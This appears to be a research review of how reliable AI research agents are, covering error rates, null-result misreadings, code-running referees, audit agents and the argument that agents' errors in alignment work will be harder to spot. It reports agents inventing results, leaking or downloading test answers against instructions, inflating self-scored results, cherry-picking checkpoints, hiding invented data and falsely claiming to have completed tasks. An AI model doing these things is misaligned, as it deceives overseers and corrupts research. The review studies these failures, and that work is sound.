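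The engineering was much better. The agents repaired faulty rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the record of model calls, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents had invented or misdescribed results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The agent studying personas gave a rival method the same training budget as its own and reported that this overturned its headline claim, although seven of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting. The two papers failed even though they seem to be nearly free of the errors that make up most counts of agents' mistakes.

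### The agents' own reviews

Each agent could send its draft to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. The final reviews made many of the same points as the experts:

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic, not verbosity |
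| Personas | The training data is small and poorly justified | Training on a harmless tone and finding no harmful action is close to true by definition |
| Personas | The method does no better than a fair alternative | The paper has no clear positive claim, only a measurement |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals can't show that none would work | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
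| TabPFN | The paper contributes nothing new that works | The method is off the shelf, weak and largely confirms what people already thought |
| TabPFN | The validation is insufficient | The agent beat its own versions of rival methods, not the released code |

The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, although its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the experts' verdicts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave similar weight to all the objections, although a few were much more serious than the rest. They also relied too much on an outside AI review tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

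These two cases don't show that AI reviewers are good at recognising bad designs, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

### What two rejections can show

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. In an aside meant only for the draft review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But the reviewing agents, which had no rival paper to defend, raised many of the same objections, so bias probably isn't the main reason for the low grades.

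Rejection by itself is weak evidence of error. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The reasons for the rejections are more informative than the scores. The agents also had no option to submit nothing, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to turn its failures into a general negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask any human to answer either question in six days.

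The researchers repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. Unlike most of the first agent's data, this agent's dataset was real and had changed over time or place. But the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and its experiments were again too small. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

### Null results in 936 agent studies

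A much larger sample comes from *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them about small language models. People chose the topics and budgets, and the agents did the coding and writing. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

The agents were careful with numbers. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. Before publishing, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, 32 times in total. Human researchers mostly correct their drafts in private, so it is hard to say whether this rate is high.

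The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (requests a service refused because it had received too many) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The agents also founded a journal, which flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed.

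An experiment can easily miss a real effect, so it is a mistake to treat a non-significant result as proof that there is none. Suppose a new training method adds 0.5 points to a score, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an agent runs the old and new methods with five seeds each. A standard t-test at the 5% level will detect the difference only about 29% of the time. An agent that reports "no effect" the other 71% of the time will be wrong. It would need 17 seeds per method to detect the difference 80% of the time.

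Researchers can fix this by reporting the range of effects consistent with the data. If the measured gain in this example were 0.2 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.9, which would show readers that the experiment had ruled out very little.

### Human researchers make the same mistake

The best-known figure for human researchers comes from *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019), a comment in *Nature* with more than 800 signatories. It reports that researchers misread non-significance as no effect in about half of 791 articles. The agents' rate is higher, at 68%, but the two samples are very different. The human articles came from journals in other fields and had passed peer review, while the agents' abstracts came from everything the agents released. An abstract also has less room than a full article to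 explain carefully what a null result means.

*Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* (Aczel, Palfi and colleagues, 2018) is a closer match because it also examined abstracts. It found 137 statements of null results in the 2015 volumes of three psychology journals, and in 72% of them researchers wrongly inferred that there was no effect. With samples of this size, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Other surveys of human work give higher figures, including *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025), which examined the discussion sections of 599 articles, and *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, which examined titles.

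| Sample | Text examined | Share that treated a null result as no effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, 2026 | 552 abstracts | 68% |
| Articles cited by Amrhein and colleagues | 791 articles | About half |
| Psychology, Aczel and colleagues | 137 statements in abstracts | 72% |
| Psychology, Murphy and colleagues | 599 discussion sections | 76% to 85% |
| Animal cognition | 44 titles | 84% |

The figures depend heavily on what counts as a misreading. Aczel and colleagues included statements such as "there was no difference between the groups", which describe only the people in the study. Those made up 48% of the statements, and only 23% claimed that the effect was absent in general. Murphy and colleagues put the share of articles that made the general claim at 54% to 62%. They also counted softer wording, such as "the groups were similar", which Aczel and colleagues had accepted as correct.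 The agents do worse than the psychologists in both studies if their 68% covers only general claims, but about the same or slightly better if it covers every statement of "no difference".

The human figures come from psychology and other sciences that rely on significance tests. None comes from machine learning, where many papers report no such test. A machine learning researcher who tries a method, sees no gain and calls it useless may be making the same mistake without computing a p-value.

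Even if agents are no more likely than people to misread a null result, they may publish more misreadings because they report more null results. Only 22.6% of the agents' studies found support for their main hypothesis. Of the 936 studies, 552 (59%) stated a null result in the abstract, and about 40% of all 936 contained a misreading. In the psychology journals, 132 of 412 abstracts stated a null result, and at most 98 of the 412 (24%) contained a misreading. Human researchers leave many null results unpublished, which lowers the number of misreadings in print but is a form of selective reporting.

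### A blinded comparison with human preprints

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. This is fairer than a comparison with conference papers because preprints don't have to pass peer review. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale without seeing who had written them. Maier gives the differences:

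| Quality | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Calibration of claims | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed for reproduction | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints. The difference was not significant, though this doesn't prove that they were equally good. The lead is therefore better evidence for that procedure than for agents in general. Human researchers might also score higher with a similar procedure.

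The agents' high score for calibration is hard to reconcile with their frequent overclaiming. Perhaps the human preprints overclaimed even more, or perhaps the Gemini models gave higher scores to cautious language, even though a text with many caveats can still draw the wrong conclusion from a null result. Agents use a lot of cautious language, and Africa described the persona paper's prose as so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had found.

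Two other results give reason to distrust ratings by AI models that read only the text. In the same project, all 21 text-only judge configurations tested failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) compared automated ratings of research ideas with those of 6,749 scientists and found only weak agreement. Rating an idea differs from rating a finished paper, but human experts should repeat at least part of the comparison that produced the two-point lead in rigour before anyone relies on it.

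Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues also compared studies of continual learning, the field concerned with how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. They compared 125 core studies by the agents with 166 papers accepted at leading conferences. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves. Only 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest comparison method, while 76% of the human papers did.

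Some of that gap comes from selection, since conferences favour papers with a successful method and nobody had filtered the agents' studies. Failing to propose a fix isn't an error in itself. But a problem found only in a custom test environment may not exist elsewhere, and a study that claims it does has the same flaw as the TabPFN agent's tests on artificial changes.

### Referees that read and referees that run code

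The agents' journal also shows how hard it is to detect these errors from the text. Its referees were language models that read only the manuscript. In a test on 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. When they then read corrected versions of those drafts, they raised the same objection to 10 of them, because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation.

That is a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 63%. Sixteen drafts are too few for precise figures, but these referees were nearly as likely to raise the objection when a paper disclosed a weakness as when it hid one, so the editor could learn almost nothing from an objection about whether the flaw was still there.

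Running code gave much clearer answers. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the agents had deposited. Scripts for criticisms the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), compared with 24 of 120 (20%) for those they had called minor. The referees could therefore tell to some extent which problems were serious, but they underrated some of them.

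Even reading the code helped a great deal. When the referees stopped work because their credit had run out, the agent that edited the journal inspected the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
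- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Reading the code was enough to find these faults, but it helps less with a question like the one about personas. Even if the word-counting program has no bugs, a referee still has to ask whether counting words is a good way to measure a trait. Many of the agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models, so a second agent may accept a bad measure for the same reason as the first.

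### Ignored evidence and confirmation bias

Agents can also err before they write a conclusion, by obtaining a relevant result and not using it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as training a model to predict the properties of materials. Others, such as identifying unknown ions in a simulated solution, required it to form and test hypotheses.

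A language model labelled each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and marked which steps depended on which. In the resulting graph, certain mistakes appear as recognisable patterns. For example, if a piece of evidence has no link to any later step, the agent gathered it and then ignored it.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
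| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent ignored evidence that it had gathered | 68% |
| The agent made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

(The 68% has nothing to do with the 68% of abstracts that misread null results.)

Some of this neglect is probably harmless. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks and in 60% of runs on hypothesis-driven ones, yet they did much better on procedural tasks. An agent following a known procedure can often disregard an intermediate result without affecting the outcome, and an agent whose first guess is right has no need to revise it. The figures are more worrying for hypothesis-driven tasks, where 63% of runs contained an untested claim.

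Better instructions alone may not fix the problem. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of model affected success far more than the choice of harness. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which helped with procedural tasks, but on harder tasks the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The study tested only three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the runs, though its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25.

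People also ignore evidence, and the best-known reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. A scientist with this bias might produce a similar graph, with many unused results and unrevised beliefs. But confirmation bias makes people neglect unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence, and Ríos-García and colleagues counted any result that the agent failed to use, whether or not it was welcome.

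In some studies, the agents' errors run in the opposite direction from confirmation bias. The TabPFN agent gave up its favoured hypotheses after only weak tests, and most of the 936 agent studies reported that their main hypothesis was not supported. The agents seem less attached to their hypotheses than human researchers are, or at least more willing to accept a negative result.

But agents also show bias. Evans found that no language model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (a prediction that an effect is absent), which human scientists do more freely. In InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 reran its training to find a checkpoint that happened to score well. Agents may also become attached to a conclusion once they have reached it. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment on a second model seemed to contradict the agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.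 The check was justified, but it is unclear whether the agent would have checked as carefully if the result had agreed with its conclusion. People often examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, so they miss errors that favour their hypothesis.

A direct test would be to give agents and human researchers the same hypothesis and the same series of results, half supporting it and half contradicting it with equal strength. If people mostly ignored the contradictory results and agents ignored both kinds equally, the two groups would be making different errors, even if they ignored the same amount of evidence.

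## Which errors are caught, and by whom

In a 2024 trial, teams of researchers found more serious coding errors without ChatGPT than with it. In a 2026 experiment, newer agents caught most of the recorded errors, including many of their own, but the scientist in charge noticed implausible results that the agents had accepted. Both people and agents find far more errors when they can search a full record of the work. Some researchers argue that agents' errors will become harder to spot than people's, and the evidence partly supports this.

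### Teams with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams, held at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few key results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers had already found errors in these papers but had not made them public.

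Teams were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, and the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The other 35 teams were AI-led. Their members could not read the paper, the code or the data, and could only pass files to ChatGPT and run the code it gave them.

| Average outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
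| Time needed to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claim, such as a fault in how the code builds a key variable. Teams with free use of ChatGPT found fewer than half as many of these as teams without it. Because the teams were assigned at random, ChatGPT is the likely cause, but the trial doesn't show how. Perhaps people looked where ChatGPT pointed them and read less of the code themselves. In later interviews, members of AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, though the recorded times show no gain. The human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata also raised that group's average considerably, because they found many more major errors than the rest.

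The 103 teams missed 85% of the known errors on average. AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, which implies that human-only teams missed a little under 80%. AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms, so their main weakness was failing to find errors.

The 37% success rate is weak evidence about current agents. The AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, and Brodeur and colleagues call the result a lower bound. The agents that Gao and Xiao used in 2026 reproduced the original estimates of all ten management papers they were given. The result for the AI-assisted teams may apply better to current assistants because it partly depends on how people behave when they have one. But a newer assistant would also find more errors itself, so relying on it should do less harm.

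### A ledger of 392 corrections

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records who made and who caught each error during real experiments. One scientist directed a lead agent and four specialist agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. The agents operated the instrument, analysed the images and chose where to measure next on a film of tiny rods. The three sessions totalled more than 50 active hours. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 went through the 4,794 messages between the participants and listed every correction.

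Adding up the three sessions gives the following:

| Who made the error | Errors | Caught by its maker | Caught by the scientist | Caught by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 21 | 2 | | 19 |
| The lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | 75 |
| A specialist agent | 145 | 39 | 26 | 80 |
| Not identified | 36 | | 2 | 34 |
| **Total** | **392** | **129** | **55** | **208** |

The scientist's errors were mostly slips, misreadings or poor estimates. The scientist named the wrong data folder, gave a value that was off by a factor of ten, and said no data had been collected when the files were already on disk. Agents caught nearly all of these errors, since checking a folder or a file takes them seconds.

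The scientist caught only about one in six of the agents' errors, but some of those were errors that the agents had overlooked. In one case, the smallest allowed step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that all the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but a fault in the program that chose the positions kept it from having any effect. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure, and that the analysis was reporting orientations for images that contained no valid peak. Someone who knows what the output should look like can catch such errors without knowing their cause.

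Lost context seems to have made the lead agent less reliable. In the second session it had a much smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the software condensed its history 21 times, versus once or twice in the other sessions. The specialists caught 59% of the lead's errors in that session, compared with 30% and 25% in the other two. Many of the errors they caught were false statements about the specialists' own programs.

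We can't tell from these counts whether the scientist or the agents were more careful. The agents made about 8 recorded errors per 100 messages and the scientist fewer than 3. But the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, and made more than twenty times as many recorded errors per word as the agents. The ledger also lists only errors that someone caught, so it gives no detection rate. Many of the errors were trivial, and 32% to 41% of the corrections in each session required no change to the code or settings. The labels are imperfect. Two OpenAI models checked the full history of each correction, including who made the error and who caught it, and accepted 84% and 79% of them. All the data come from one scientist at one instrument.

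### Searching the record with an audit agent

The X-ray team caught its errors while working. A reviewer usually arrives later and has much less information. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that can search the full record would help. Their research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves every request, result and version of its code. A separate audit agent can then answer questions about the work, trace a claim to its source or rerun an analysis.

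The researchers had the system write a paper about a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then planted errors in the text that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people had up to an hour to review it. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

| Result | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
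| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The fourteenfold difference in planted errors found is imprecise. The four people without an audit agent averaged 0.25, meaning they found one planted error between them, and one more would have halved the ratio. Still, the gap is too large to ignore. The second group had both the records and the assistant, so the trial can't separate their benefits. Some of the reported problems that matched no planted error may have been real, because a paper written by an agent may contain errors that nobody planted.

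When the audit agent reported a numerical error, one of the reviewers pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim.

In a second experiment, agents did the auditing alone. Queen and colleagues took five different sets of 50 claims from a report by DiscoveryAgent on classifying stars and altered 25 claims in each set to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. With only the report, it did worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims, probably because it missed most of the altered ones. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, logs and code also greatly improved an AI judge's accuracy.

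A record is less useful if it is badly organised. The auditors did worse when the researchers ran the same test on the records of two other systems. In one report, the researchers deleted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence, though present in the files, was spread over several experiments. Litvak's AI reviewers also had trouble detecting omissions.

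Planted errors of this kind contradict the record by design, which makes them easier to find than a fault in the experiment itself. But an audit agent also traced a real fault in the protein project, identifying the round in which DiscoveryAgent had disobeyed its instructions and downloaded the held-out test data from the internet. The researchers went back to the last clean version, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. They also excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's answers online. Agents can therefore leak test data when they can access it, even though Luo and colleagues saw no ordinary leakage in their cleaner test.

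### One sign error, three manuscripts

An error that nobody catches early can spread to work that builds on it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions.

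The three withdrawals suggest that at least 0.4% of the manuscripts had fatal errors, since few people can have read much of the collection by then. All three were withdrawn because of the same mistake. Three papers that each had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error would all fail about once in a million cases, but if they all depended on one step with a 1% chance of being wrong, they would all fail about once in a hundred.

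Human papers can also share an error. The leak in the 2016 study of civil war spread to two later papers and went uncorrected for years, whereas the sign error lasted less than a day after publication. However, a wrong sign in a proof may be easier to identify than a leak in a dataset, and OpenAI could withdraw all three manuscripts immediately because it controlled them.

### The argument that agents' errors will be harder to spot

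Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and one plan is to have agents do more and more of it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could produce convincing but false evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

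They start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour after release. Humans and agents will both make errors on such tasks that nobody detects. The paper gives five reasons why the agents' errors should be harder to find:

1. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that judges miss.
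2. Agents make unfamiliar mistakes, which reviewers may not think to look for.
3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more alike.
4. Agents produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry, and the links between results become harder to follow.
5. Some of the arguments may be beyond human understanding.

In most fields, later work eventually exposes mistakes, but a mistake in alignment research might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment research by agents could contain more errors after human review than equivalent research by people. They acknowledge that many of the errors agents make today are fairly easy to catch.

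#### Training to look right

The first premise is that training makes the remaining errors harder to spot. This could be true even if training reduces the number of errors that get past reviewers. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and that an untrained agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Training then targets the 74 errors that the reviewers caught:

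| Invented case | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Training removes the 74 errors | 8 | 18 | 35% | 17 |
| Training removes half and makes the other half subtle | 8 | 55 | 20% | 50 |

Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in both trained cases, as the premise implies, but the number they miss falls in one case and almost doubles in the other. With these figures, training does harm if it turns more than about one in seven of the errors that reviewers would have caught into subtle ones. Whether training helps therefore depends on how often it teaches an agent to hide an error instead of avoiding it.

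Nobody has measured this for research agents. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, instructions that forbade agents to stop hardly changed how often they invented data, but made them hide it much more often. This is the harmful pattern, though it came from instructions rather than training. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which 29% of GPT-5.5's samples contained a false claim to have completed an impossible coding task. The 936 agent studies offer some evidence for the milder pattern, since their numbers were accurate where other agents could recompute them, but their conclusions were often wrong where no such check existed.

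#### Unfamiliar mistakes

Agents make some mistakes that few people would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. In a real case, DiscoveryAgent tried to group related genes by the first letters of their names. It treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as one family, which makes no biological sense. The mistake undermined the conclusion of that round of research, and the researchers learned of it only in a later audit.

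But some unfamiliar mistakes are easy to spot. The scientist at the synchrotron saw at once that the measurements lay on the wrong grid. How plausible the result looks probably matters more than how strange the cause is, and the gene families went unnoticed because they led to an ordinary-looking result. A direct test would give reviewers equally serious errors by people and by agents, and compare how many of each they found. The trials described here didn't do that. The known errors in the reproduction trial came from human researchers, and Queen and colleagues planted the errors they used.

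#### Shared errors and the volume of research

There is good evidence that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. For example, almost all of Gao and Xiao's Codex agents measured trading volume in shares. When estimates have an error in common, averaging them doesn't remove it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model has no hidden goals. Ten independent results would be strong evidence, but if all ten rely on one doubtful theory of how models behave, they are not much stronger evidence than one paper. Human researchers in the same field also share assumptions. The finance studies suggest that how much more alike agents are depends on the task and on how many different models are involved.

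The volume of research already makes it hard to check. FARS finished a paper about every two and a half hours. In the reproduction trial, a human-only team typically spent up to 21 person-hours on a paper (three people for up to seven hours) and still missed most of the known errors. At 21 hours each, reviewing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years for one person working full time. A group of professional mathematicians also objected to the volume of that release, which they saw as a display of power and not a scholarly presentation.

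Agents can both write and review papers, so the amount of checking can grow with the amount of research, but this helps only if the checks are good. The AI reviewers at the Agents4Science conference raised a concern about only 13.8% of the faulty claims, while the guest editor of the agents' own journal found many serious faults by running code. The checker should also be separate from the researcher. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which agents inflated their results when they could score themselves, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data. In response, Zhong and colleagues had one separate agent do the scoring and another audit every run.

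The fifth premise, about arguments that people can't follow, concerns future systems more than present ones. The faults in agents' experiments so far have been easy to understand once someone pointed them out. Software can check a formal mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read, but no comparable program exists for deciding whether an experiment measures the right thing.

#### Pleasing reviewers and keeping logs

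One reply to the argument is that human researchers also write to please reviewers, because their careers depend on it, and every error in a published paper has got past someone. Human errors can also lean towards the result the researcher wants, as the statcheck figures suggest for psychology. Bowkis and colleagues accept that all research is under this pressure but think agents are under more. That is plausible, because training adjusts a model after a huge number of judgements, while a researcher receives a few reviews a year. The size of the difference in pressure is unknown, though.

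Agents can leave a complete record of their work, which people rarely do. Luthra and colleagues cite an attempt by Kalinin and colleagues to work out from microscope records why operators had made their decisions, but the records alone were not enough to recover the reasons fully. A reviewer can often look up which runs an agent made, which data it used and what it wrote about its choices at the time. The agent's explanations may be wrong, but the files its programs produced are much harder to dispute.

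Logs give reviewers an advantage in catching agents' errors that they don't have with most human errors, but only if they receive the logs. A reader who has only the paper has no more to go on than the auditor that scored 0.268. Whether agents' misreported numbers, leaks and hidden reruns are harder to spot than people's therefore depends largely on whether those who run the agents release the logs.

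Logs help much less with the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, such as whether counting cheerful words is a good way to measure a model's personality.
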